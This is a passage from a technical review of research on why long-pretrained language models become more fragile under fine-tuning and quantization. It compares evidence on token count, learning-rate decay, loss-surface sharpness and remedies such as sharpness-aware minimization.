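Unlike rounding, fine-tuning makes changes that follow the gradient of a new task and accumulate over many steps, and a lower learning rate makes them smaller. It may move some weights a long way and barely change others. Rounding also doesn't train the model on anything, so its effects measure the model's sensitivity to weight changes but not its plasticity, or ability to learn. The quantization formulas therefore support the idea that longer pretraining makes existing mechanisms easier to disturb, but they can't show whether longer pretraining also gives fine-tuning more mechanisms to reuse.

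*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* offers an explanation based on how much the weights change during pretraining. Early in training, they change a lot between checkpoints, so the model has to work across a fairly wide range of weight values. Later they change less, and rounding can push them outside the narrow range they have recently occupied. This is plausible, but a falling learning rate also makes weights change less, so the explanation does not separate the effect of long training from that of learning rate decay.

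### Fine-tuning results from 15 million to 7 billion parameters

No one seems to have fitted a comparable formula for how damage from fine-tuning depends on both parameters and pretraining tokens. Springer and colleagues came closest with their 15M, 30M and 90M models, which covered about 270 to 8,500 tokens per parameter at the smallest size and 44 to 1,400 at the largest. They plotted each size separately and did not fit one formula to all three.

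Their experiments could still help distinguish the explanations. The inflection point should come at twice as many tokens for the 30M model as for the 15M model if it depends on tokens per parameter, and at the same count for both if it depends on total tokens. The 27% shift that the rounding formula gives would be hard to detect because each token budget was double the previous one.

Springer and colleagues saw no decline at 7B up to 3 trillion tokens. They tested checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from 0.08 to 3.9 trillion tokens and of LLM360-Amber, another open 7B model, from 0.12 to 1.3 trillion.

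We can learn little from Amber, because its training stopped well before the 2.5 trillion tokens at which OLMo-1B began to decline. OLMo-2-7B passed that point, which is some evidence against a threshold in total tokens that is the same for every model size. But it had only about 430 tokens per parameter at 3 trillion tokens and 560 at its last checkpoint, whereas OLMo-1B had over 2,000 at 3 trillion. A 7B model would need 14 trillion tokens to reach 2,000, so we can't tell whether size protects a model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters or whether the 7B model hadn't been trained for long enough.

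If the inflection point after fine-tuning also grew as N^0.34, as in the rounding formula, moving from 1B to 7B would raise it from 2.5 trillion tokens to about 4.9 trillion. The OLMo-2-7B checkpoints were all trained on fewer tokens than that. This is only a rough guess, because fine-tuning need not follow the same exponent and the two OLMo models differ in more than size. Kim and colleagues found that OLMo-7B also forgot more as its pretraining lengthened, so size evidently doesn't remove the underlying trend.

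### Larger models forget less at a similar ratio

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, varied size while keeping the ratio nearly constant. They pretrained five models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on roughly 100 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned them on text from 12 domains and measured the rise in pretraining loss. When fine-tuning included no pretraining text, the rise followed

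ΔL = A · D_f^β / N^α + E

where D_f is the number of fine-tuning tokens and A, E, α and β depend on the domain. For research papers, α was 0.74. With 30 million fine-tuning tokens, the fitted constants give a rise of 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest. The exponent was 0.32 for general web text and 0.81 for books, so doubling the size removed between about 20% and 43% of the part of forgetting that depends on size.

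Doubling both parameters and tokens increased the damage in the rounding experiments but reduced it here. One reason may be that a larger model needs to change less to learn a new task, an advantage that doesn't apply to rounding.

The learning rate could also be part of the reason. Bethune and colleagues set it to one thirtieth of each model's peak pretraining rate, which was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones, so the larger models were fine-tuned at a lower rate. A smooth curve fits all five sizes well, which suggests that the lower rate is not the main cause, but a comparison at one rate would be more convincing. Their ratio of about 100 tokens per parameter is also far below the range where OLMo-1B declined. Later work matched runs at 800 tokens per parameter, which is still below that range.

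### EvoLM: size and token count varied together

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters on 10 to 320 billion tokens of educational web text, completing the learning-rate decay in every run. For the main comparisons, they trained the 1B and 4B models on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, and fine-tuned them on 100,000 worked problems. They also trained some models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

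The table shows accuracy when the model answers each question 16 times and its most common answer is graded. The first number in each pair was measured after supervised fine-tuning, and the second after reinforcement learning as well. "Other reasoning" covers code, logic, tables and common sense.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Mathematics | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
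| 1B | 80B | 80 | 14.1% / 21.4% | 24.6% / 31.0% |
| 1B | 160B | 160 | 14.2% / 22.5% | 25.6% / 31.6% |
| 1B | 320B | 320 | 16.1% / 25.0% | 24.8% / 29.9% |
| 4B | 80B | 20 | 13.2% / 20.0% | 23.4% / 29.6% |
| 4B | 160B | 40 | 26.4% / 34.8% | 26.0% / 33.2% |

Longer pretraining slightly improved the 1B model's mathematics scores, but its scores on other reasoning tasks fell slightly after 160 billion tokens. Qi and colleagues take this as support for Springer and colleagues' finding, and conclude that the benefit of pretraining saturates at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

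The evidence for saturation is better than the evidence for harm. The declines are only 0.8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.7 after reinforcement learning. Over the same interval, the model's score on other reasoning tasks, with one answer per question, rose from 23.8% to 25.3% after supervised fine-tuning and from 28.2% to 28.3% after reinforcement learning. A decline of 1 or 2 points at one token count could easily be noise in this pipeline, because changing only the share of general text in the extra 50 billion tokens moved accuracy on school mathematics between 15.2% and 21.0%, with no steady trend.

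The comparison between sizes is even harder to interpret. At 80 billion tokens, the 4B model did slightly worse than the 1B model, although the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a much lower pretraining loss for it (2.27 against 2.41). At 160 billion tokens, its mathematics score after supervised fine-tuning was twice as high. Qi and colleagues infer that extra parameters help only once pretraining reaches saturation. But 160 billion tokens is only 40 per parameter for the 4B model, well below their own estimate of where saturation begins. Poor settings or bad luck in the 80-billion-token run would explain the jump at least as well.

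The 1B model trained on 320 billion tokens and the 4B model trained on 80 billion used the same pretraining compute and have similar predicted losses, so comparing them is close to the choice a developer faces. After fine-tuning, the 1B model did better on both groups of tasks, despite having been trained on 16 times as many tokens per parameter. If the 4B run is reliable, pretraining on 320 tokens per parameter did not visibly harm the 1B model's ability to learn the new task.

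*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives another reason to accept some overtraining. A small model takes little compute to run, so a developer can let it make several attempts at each question. When the comparison included these repeated attempts, the best overtrained models still beat compute-optimal ones after fine-tuning on three question-answering datasets. Fine-tuning reduced their advantage, as one would expect if long-trained models are harder to adapt.

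### The capacity argument

A natural explanation for all this is that a model with a fixed number of weights can store only a limited amount. If long pretraining has filled a small model's capacity, fine-tuning can add something new only by overwriting something old. A larger model, or one with less pretraining, would still have unused capacity.

Researchers have estimated how much models can store by training them on patternless data, which they can only memorize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found that GPT-style models hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li got lower estimates using made-up biographies, about 2 bits per parameter when the model saw each fact 1,000 times during training and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times.

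At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 1B model can hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes, though this figure alone doesn't determine when pretraining fills it. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts that such a model will have a loss of 2.58 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token after a compute-optimal 20 billion tokens. Storing the text exactly would thus take about 74 billion bits, some 20 times the model's capacity, so even a compute-optimal model must keep general patterns and discard most details. Morris and colleagues found that once their models were full, they memorized less of individual texts and generalized more. A model can therefore keep improving long after its capacity for memorization is full. In the runs of Sardana and colleagues, the loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter.

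In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested the argument more directly. They pretrained two 6M-parameter models, one on 20 tokens per parameter and one on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish. During fine-tuning, they penalized any change in the model's predictions on text it had generated itself, which resembles its pretraining text. With this penalty, the first model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the second could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

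The team also compared several token counts at one size, and several sizes at the same pretraining loss. Every model reached the target loss in Spanish under a weak penalty, but forgot a great deal. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but the small or long-trained models then failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data. Larger models forgot less at equal pretraining loss, so loss alone does not predict the damage, as the quantization formulas also imply.

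This is good evidence that capacity can limit fine-tuning in a tiny model trained for an extremely long time, but it is less clear that the limit matters for ordinary fine-tuning of larger models. At 3.7 bits per token, a fine-tuning set of 10 million tokens contains 37 million bits, about 1% of what a 1B model can hold. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models of various sizes on mathematics, protecting the old predictions reduced forgetting much more than adding parameters did.

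Overwriting also can't explain why noise and rounding do more damage after longer pretraining, because neither gives the model anything new to store. A looser version of the argument might explain this. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer pretraining packs more information into the same weights, so any disturbance destroys more of it. They also speculate that features learned late depend on earlier ones, in which case damage to an early feature would spread. Damage could not spread this way in the two-layer linear model because its features were independent.

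### A lower learning rate can reduce forgetting at the same size

The main reply to the capacity argument is that how much a model forgets when it learns a task depends on the fine-tuning settings. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a lower learning rate preserved far more general ability while performance on the new task stayed comparable. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* reports the same for four 1B models. When two runs reached the same training loss on the instructions, the one with the higher learning rate had lost more general ability. Limited capacity can't explain this difference, because the models had the same number of parameters and fit the new data equally well.

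In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. A lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. The researchers saw the same general pattern in the 14B version and concluded that limited capacity alone does not explain forgetting.

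They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions and found settings at which it lost essentially none of its earlier abilities. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio at which OLMo-1B peaked. Severe forgetting is evidently avoidable at 8B even when the ratio is high. But the experiment used only the final pretrained model, so an earlier checkpoint might have done even better.

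Gentler settings don't always solve the problem of forgetting. Joshi and colleagues chose the settings that gave Qwen2.5-7B the best sum of new and earlier ability, but it still lost 9.9 points of earlier ability while gaining 23.3 points on American bar exam questions. When they limited the loss to 3 points, the gain fell to 7.3. They also found that the overall distance the weights moved did not reliably identify the runs with severe forgetting. The direction of the change must matter too, so distance and average sensitivity are not enough to predict forgetting.

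Experiments by Marek and colleagues suggest how both sides can be right. In their 6M-parameter models, lowering the fine-tuning learning rate reduced forgetting, but only down to a certain rate. Below that rate, halving it doubled the steps needed to reach the same Spanish loss without further reducing forgetting. Better settings can therefore prevent some forgetting, while the rest may be due to limited capacity.

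OLMo-1B's decline seems mostly avoidable, because Patil and colleagues' loss smoothing worked on its last checkpoint. If the model had lacked the capacity to learn the instructions while keeping its older abilities, mixing in pretraining text should have made the instructions harder to learn.

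## 2025 to 2026: whether token count or learning-rate decay is responsible

Gentler fine-tuning can protect a long-trained model, but it doesn't explain why the model became fragile. In OLMo-1B's public checkpoints, the learning rate fell as the token count rose, so either could have caused the fragility. Three teams have since found evidence that learning-rate decay matters more. They argue that decay leaves a model in a sharper region of the loss surface, where any change to the weights does more damage. The main evidence for token count comes from small models that Springer and colleagues trained. These models became more sensitive with longer pretraining, even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero.

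### Forgetting depends on distance and curvature

For small changes, forgetting is roughly half the model's sensitivity times the square of the distance its weights move. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express this sensitivity as a curvature:

forgetting ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ, with κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖²

Δ is the change in the weights, ‖Δ‖ is its length, H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss, and κ is the curvature along the direction of the move. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 100 along one and 1 along the other. Moving 0.1 in the steep direction raises the loss by ½ × 0.01 × 100, or 0.5. A move of the same size in the flat direction raises it by 0.005.

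Researchers who measure a pretrained model's sharpness don't know in which direction fine-tuning will move its weights. They usually report either the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction (100 in the example), or its trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions (101). Neither number determines the damage from a particular fine-tuning run, because the run may follow the steep directions or avoid them.

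The formula is also only approximate. It underestimated the damage from large changes in Springer and colleagues' 30M models, but usually overestimated the damage when Watts and colleagues fine-tuned 60M models on code. In the 60M models, the error grew with longer pretraining and higher fine-tuning learning rates. Both teams found the formula accurate for small changes. It is probably better at predicting which of two models will forget more than how much either will forget.

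### The edge of stability

The learning rate can limit sharpness because training becomes unstable where the loss curves too steeply. Along one direction, let the loss be ½λx², where λ is the curvature and x the distance from the lowest point. The gradient is λx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x_new = (1 − ηλ) x

With η = 0.01 and λ = 150, x becomes −0.5x. The step overshoots the lowest point but ends closer to it. With λ = 250, x becomes −1.5x, so every step ends farther away than the last. Steps move farther away when λ is above 2/η, which is 200 here.

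In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. They called the rise progressive sharpening and the plateau the edge of stability. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises this limit from 200 to 2,000, so the model can become much sharper.

Measured sharpness rises far less than the 2/η ceiling. Yano and colleagues found that 1B models pretrained with learning-rate decay were about two to three times as sharp as one pretrained without it. Some of their schedules decayed to 10% of the peak, which raises the ceiling tenfold, and others decayed to zero, where 2/η has no upper limit. A higher ceiling only allows sharpness to grow, and late in the decay the steps may be too small to carry the weights into much sharper regions before training ends. They also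 measured the trace of the Hessian, whereas the ceiling applies to its largest eigenvalue.

There is a further complication, because the ceiling of 2/η holds for plain gradient descent. Developers normally train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the step for each weight. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) shows that under Adam a different quantity settles at a ceiling. This is the preconditioned sharpness, the curvature after the same rescaling. Its ceiling is

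(2/η) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ controls how much of its earlier direction each step keeps. At the usual value of 0.9, the ceiling is 38/η. A tenfold decay still raises it tenfold, but ordinary sharpness, which determines the damage from noise, has no such limit. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), it can keep rising during training even while the preconditioned sharpness stays at its ceiling.

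The experiments with Adam also computed each step from the whole training set, while language models are trained on a small batch at a time. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) uses a measure of curvature that takes less computation, and is the first to demonstrate progressive sharpening and the edge of stability in language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The same process therefore seems to occur at realistic sizes, which is a reason to expect learning-rate decay to increase sharpness, but we cannot use 2/η to predict by how much.

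### Rounding error jumps when the learning rate decays

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) rounded the weights of hundreds of public checkpoints to three and four bits. The checkpoints came from six model families, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The error measure was the relative rise in loss, so an increase from 2.00 to 2.10 counts as 5%.

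SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, is especially informative because its developers held the learning rate constant for about 10 of its 11 trillion pretraining tokens. The rounding error rose quickly at first, stayed fairly level for most of the run, and rose sharply when the learning rate began to decay. Accuracy on 12 benchmarks showed a similar pattern, with more fluctuation. In the OLMo-2 models, the error rose gradually during a slow cosine decay and then sharply during a short, steep linear one.

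The timing alone does not prove that decay was responsible. OLMo-2's developers switched to higher-quality text for the steep decay, so the change in data might have contributed. Lower loss is another possible cause, because rounding might do more damage to a model that predicts text better. SmolLM3's loss on unseen text fell quickly at first and again during the decay, roughly mirroring the rises in its rounding error.

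To separate these causes, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues pretrained a 160M model on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, with separate decays starting at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion. The error from rounding rose slightly during the constant phase and jumped in every decay, but it ended at about the same level after each one. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 2.97 for a model of this size after 12 billion tokens and 2.69 after 100 billion, so neither the additional tokens nor the lower loss seems to have made rounding much more harmful.

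The team also repeated some of the experiments behind Kumar and colleagues' quantization law, which had linked more training tokens to greater damage. Rounding error again grew with the token count under the original cosine schedule. Under warmup-stable-decay, it grew more slowly in a 70M model and did not grow in the 160M model. This suggests that the law partly reflects the choice of schedule, but token count may still have an effect because the error still grew in the smaller model.

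Measurements of the Hessian support the sharpness explanation. While the learning rate was constant, the largest eigenvalue rose early and the rest stayed small. During decay, all 25 eigenvalues the team tracked increased. The trace stayed level until decay began and then surged, much as the rounding error did.

Among 160M-parameter models pretrained with different peak learning rates, rounding moved the weights farther in the models with higher rates but raised their loss less, because the loss was flatter around their weights. Factors other than the final learning rate also matter. A cosine run with a much higher peak had less rounding error than the warmup-stable-decay runs, even though its learning rate was lower than theirs during their decay.

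Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase also lowers a model's loss, as decay does, because it cancels some of the noise that large steps leave behind. In the 160M model, averaging lowered the loss less than decay did, but after rounding to three bits the averaged model had the lower loss. Lowering the loss therefore need not make a model as fragile as decay does.

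### SmolLM3 forgets more once decay begins

Rounding does not teach a model anything new, so these results might not carry over to fine-tuning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) tested whether they do, using public checkpoints of models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Calculating Hessian eigenvalues for models of this size takes too much computation, so the team estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how far the model's next-token predictions changed. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Unlike sensitivity, this estimate counts any change in the predictions, not only changes for the worse. It closely followed the largest eigenvalue for checkpoints of a 14M Pythia model, which is small enough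 for an exact calculation.

Sharpness grew during pretraining in all five models tested. In three of them, the learning rate fell gradually as the token count rose, so they do little to separate the two possible causes. The other two, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, used a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Their sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and surged once the learning rate began to fall.

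The team then fine-tuned checkpoints for 500 steps on Anthropic-HH and measured the drop in average accuracy on six general benchmarks. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints generally forgot more. For SmolLM3, forgetting jumped just as the pretraining learning rate began to fall. By then the model had been trained on about 3,300 tokens per parameter, well beyond the roughly 2,000 at which OLMo-1B's fine-tuned performance peaked. So a high ratio of tokens to parameters is not enough to cause the jump while the learning rate stays constant.

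### Measuring how far features rotate

Fine-tuning also changed SmolLM3's internal representations more after decay began. To measure this, Rofin and colleagues ran the base model and the fine-tuned one on the same text and recorded their activations at a given layer. For each model, they found the k directions along which the activations vary most. These directions span a subspace, much as two directions span a plane, and the team measured the angles between the two subspaces:

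mean principal angle = (1/k) Σ arccos σᵢ(Q_base Q_FTᵀ)

The rows of Q_base and Q_FT are the k directions in each model, and σᵢ is the i-th singular value of their product. Each singular value is the cosine of one angle. For example, if two planes in three-dimensional space are tilted 30 degrees from each other, they share a line, so one angle is zero and the other is 30 degrees, and their mean is 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians. The mean is zero for identical subspaces and about 1.57 radians for perpendicular ones.

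The measure misses some changes, since fine-tuning can rearrange features within a subspace without tilting it. But for Gemma 3 1B, it correlated almost perfectly with a measure based on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into individual features. In SmolLM3, the angles between the subspaces of the base and fine-tuned models stayed constant for checkpoints from the stable phase and rose sharply for those from the learning-rate decay phase.

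The team also investigated why large steps rotate features more. For each of the first 100 fine-tuning steps of OLMo-1B, they measured the loss and the rotation at several points along the step. Rotation grew in proportion to the distance along the step, but the loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off or rose. Suppose that half a step lowers the loss by 0.08 and rotates the features by 0.01 radians, while the full step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates them by 0.02 radians. If every step behaved alike and the rotations added up, lowering the loss by 0.8 would take ten half steps and rotate the features by 0.10 radians, or eight full steps and rotate them by 0.16 radians.

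When the team instead compared checkpoints at a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, the later, sharper ones behaved as if the rate were higher. Their steps overshot the lowest point more often and rotated the features more. The edge-of-stability calculation gives a reason for this. The result of a step depends on the product ηλ, so doubling the curvature λ has the same effect as doubling the learning rate η. But OLMo-1B's later checkpoints had also been trained on more tokens, so this comparison doesn't show what made them sharper.

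### The same effect in a diagonal network

Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a diagonal linear network with 100 inputs, where the strength of each input i is the product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ. Pretraining had set the strengths of inputs 23 to 66, while the new task needed inputs 0 to 45. Because there were fewer fine-tuning examples than inputs, the network could fit every example perfectly while still using inputs that the new task did not need.

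Runs with small steps preserved more of those pretrained inputs than runs with large steps. When two runs had the same learning rate but different initial sharpness, the one that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more.

Such a network can also become sharper without learning anything. If uᵢ and vᵢ are both 1, their product is 1 and the trace of the Hessian of ½(uᵢvᵢ − 1)² is uᵢ² + vᵢ² = 2. If uᵢ is 4 and vᵢ is 0.25, the product is still 1, but the trace is about 16. In Springer and colleagues' two-layer network, by contrast, sharpness increased because the network had learned more features. If real models behave more like the numerical example, greater fragility need not mean that pretraining has given them more mechanisms for fine-tuning to disrupt.

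### A direct test that failed

Rofin and colleagues say their evidence linking decay to sharpness is correlational and that they "technically cannot claim causality", but they did try to test causality directly. They continued pretraining from a late checkpoint in SmolLM3's stable phase for 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens. One run kept the learning rate constant, and the other lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps.

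If decay causes sharpening, the second run should have become sharper. But sharpness followed a similar course in both runs and may have fallen slightly. The team suggests that the run was too short or that switching to a different text collection disturbed it. Both reasons are plausible. The decay in this test lasted about 2 billion tokens, compared with roughly a trillion for the original decay. Still, this was the team's only experiment that changed just the schedule, and it did not support their explanation.

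### Pretraining without any decay

Yano and colleagues ran the missing comparison with full-length pretraining runs. They pretrained models of the same size on the same text for the same number of tokens, changing only the learning-rate schedule. One model kept a constant learning rate after warmup. Six others used a cosine, linear or warmup-stable-decay schedule, each ending at either 10% of the peak rate or zero.

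The team fine-tuned all of them on the Tülu 3 instruction mixture. They tried eight learning rates for each model and kept the one with the best AlpacaEval score. For models with only ordinary pretraining, the final score is the average of AlpacaEval, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). In some experiments, the team added mid-training before fine-tuning, which is a further stage of training on selected text, and used more benchmarks. The table compares the constant-rate model with the best decayed model in each column.

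| Model and training | Base model's loss | Base benchmarks (points) | After fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 350B tokens | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B, 500B tokens | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2T tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2T tokens, with 500B of mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

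In every row, the constant-rate model was worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. This also held in the 2-trillion-token runs, at about 2,000 tokens per parameter. A particularly clear comparison is between two 8B models that both had a constant rate during pretraining. Letting the rate decay during mid-training, rather than keeping it constant, improved the base model by 2.1 points but made the fine-tuned model 2.5 points worse.

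The gains are small, and each schedule appears to have had only one pretraining run. Among the decayed 1B models trained on 350 billion tokens, scores after fine-tuning varied by 0.9 points, so a lead of 0.3 means little by itself. It is more convincing that the constant-rate model came first in all three of the top rows. If the schedule made no difference, it would have a one-in-seven chance of coming first in each row and about a 1 in 340 chance of coming first in all three. Its lead is also measured against the best of six noisy scores, which puts it at a disadvantage.

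Flatness is a less certain explanation for the gains. Across the seven 1B models, sharpness correlated at −0.71 with performance after fine-tuning. With so few models, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The constant-rate model may also account for much of the correlation. Another explanation for the gains is that this model had not yet benefited from decay. Fine-tuning lowered the learning rate to zero, which may have removed noise in the weights that decay had already removed from the other models. That would explain why the constant-rate model caught up, but not why it finished ahead.

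The average score also includes both AlpacaEval, which mainly tests what fine-tuning taught, and MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge from pretraining. A higher average could mean that the constant-rate model learned the instructions better, forgot less, or both.

### Separately decayed runs still grew more sensitive

Springer and colleagues trained small models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, decaying the learning rate to zero in every run. Sensitivity rose with each doubling of the token count, so the final learning rate alone does not explain the increase. Watts and colleagues found the same trend in separately trained models with up to 3,200 tokens per parameter. With longer pretraining, the pretraining loss curved more steeply along the path that fine-tuning took, and rounding did more damage.

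But the longer runs also had longer decays. Under a cosine schedule that decays to zero, the learning rate is below a tenth of its peak for nearly the last fifth of a run, which is about 0.7 billion tokens in Springer and colleagues' shortest runs and 24 billion in their longest. If sharpness grows gradually once the learning rate is low, the models in the longest runs had 32 times as long to become sharp.

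Watts and colleagues found evidence that the length of the learning-rate decay affects the results of fine-tuning. They pretrained 60M-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, always lowering the learning rate to 10% of its peak but varying the length of the decay. The base model was best when the decay took up 20% of the run. After fine-tuning on code, the shortest decay, 5% of the run, gave the best combinations of new learning and retained ability. The models had the same token count and final learning rate, so neither can explain the difference.

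Each design therefore rules out a different simple explanation.

| Comparison | Held constant | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from SmolLM3's stable phase | Size and learning rate | Sharpness and feature rotation stay flat | More tokens always make a model fragile |
| Decay or no decay (Yano and colleagues) | Size, text and token count | No decay gives a better fine-tuned model | The schedule makes no difference |
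| Separate runs, all decayed to zero (Springer and colleagues) | Size and final learning rate | Sensitivity rises with tokens | The final learning rate is the only cause |
| Decays of different lengths (Watts and colleagues) | Size, token count and final learning rate | Shorter decay forgets less | Only token count and the final rate matter |

The results are consistent if a high, constant learning rate keeps a model fairly flat and decay lets it become sharper, with the amount depending on how long the decay lasts. The token count would then matter partly because developers usually lengthen the decay along with the rest of the run. In OLMo-1B, token count and decay changed together, so decay probably accounts for much of the decline between 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens, though no one has retrained that model with a different schedule to check.

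Token count may still have an effect of its own. Rounding error grew with tokens in Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' 70M model, even under warmup-stable-decay, and in Watts and colleagues' 60M models, where decay always took up the last 10% of the run. But the longer 60M runs also had longer decays, so that result again mixes the two effects. A team could separate them by taking checkpoints at several token counts from one run at a constant learning rate, decaying each over the same number of tokens, and fine-tuning the results. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' 160M experiment came close to this design, but it tested only rounding, not fine-tuning, and stopped at about 625 tokens per parameter.

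### Whether overtrained models are more or less plastic

These papers also appear to disagree about plasticity. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as "shifted towards plasticity", meaning they learn new features and lose old ones more readily. Yano and colleagues describe the sharper models produced by learning-rate decay as less adaptable, and Kim and colleagues found that late OLMo checkpoints learned fewer new facts than earlier ones.

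Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of "plasticity". Rofin and colleagues measure how far a model's features and general abilities change during fine-tuning, which is closer to sensitivity. Watts and colleagues measure how well a model learns a new task, using the loss on new examples from that task. A model can change a great deal without learning much. In their main results, Rofin and colleagues report the loss only on the fine-tuning examples, and they acknowledge that this cannot show how to balance forgetting against performance on new examples.

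Greater sharpness can help or hinder learning. Yano and colleagues found that decayed models were sharper on both the fine-tuning data and the pretraining text. In the one-dimensional example above, a step multiplies the loss by (1 − ηλ)². The table shows how much of the new task's loss remains after one step at two learning rates.

| Curvature of the new task's loss | Learning rate 0.002 | Learning rate 0.01 |
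|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81% | 25% |
| 150 | 49% | 25% |
| 250 | 25% | 225% |

The sharpest model learns fastest at the lower rate, but at the higher rate it overshoots so far that its loss more than doubles. Real models have many directions with different curvatures, but Kim and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. The final OLMo-1B checkpoint learned fewer new facts than the earliest one only at the higher learning rates.

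## 2026: training choices that keep long-trained models adaptable

In 2026, several teams tested whether more pretraining tokens always make a model more brittle. They changed other parts of the training recipe, and some of their models forgot much less than others with the same number of tokens. Some of the changes apply during pretraining, while others apply during fine-tuning and can therefore be used by a developer who has only the finished checkpoint.

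### Sharpness-aware minimization

The most direct remedy for sharpness is to penalize it during pretraining. Watts and colleagues did this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021. Ordinary training looks for weights θ with a low loss L. SAM looks for weights that still have a low loss after the worst small change ε:

minimize over θ: max L(θ + ε), for all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

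The radius ρ was 0.05 in these experiments. Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so each training step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights θ.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Go back to θ and update the weights with the second gradient.

Suppose training could end at either of two minima. The first has a loss of 2.80 and a curvature of 100 in its steepest direction, and the second has a loss of 2.85 and a curvature of 20. A move of 0.05 in the steepest direction adds ½ × 100 × 0.05² = 0.125 to the first loss and 0.025 to the second. The worst nearby losses are 2.925 and 2.875, so SAM favours the second minimum, even though ordinary training favours the first.

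With small batches, SAM should mainly reduce the trace of the Hessian. A lower trace does not necessarily protect a model during fine-tuning, because fine-tuning may move the weights along the steep directions that remain.

In practice, pretraining with SAM reduced forgetting. Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens, using either SAM or AdamW alone. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets at many learning rates and compared forgetting at equal loss on the new task. For the 60M models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on StarCoder code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after AdamW and 0.1 after SAM. The benefit was smallest for Tülu-3 instructions, probably because they most resemble the pretraining text.

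SAM's advantage on StarCoder grew between 12 and 192 billion tokens because the AdamW models became more fragile with longer pretraining. Part of that trend may come from the learning rate, since lower peak rates increased forgetting in a separate test. The team chose the peak rate that gave AdamW the lowest pretraining loss, and for the 60M model it fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. The SAM models used the same peak rates, so the learning rate can't explain why they forgot less.

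Slower learning alone does not explain SAM's benefit. SAM models had a similar or slightly higher pretraining loss, so SAM might have helped only by slowing learning, as stopping pretraining early would. To test this, the team compared 60M checkpoints with equal pretraining loss. As the AdamW models' base loss fell towards 3.43, their pretraining loss after fine-tuning began to rise on three of the datasets, which is catastrophic overtraining. The SAM models kept improving up to the longest runs, at 3,200 tokens per parameter.

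The team also compared the 20M, 60M and 150M models at 800 tokens per parameter (16, 48 and 120 billion tokens, respectively). SAM's advantage was larger at 60M and 150M than at 20M. This suggests SAM may also help larger models, but the range of sizes tested is narrow.

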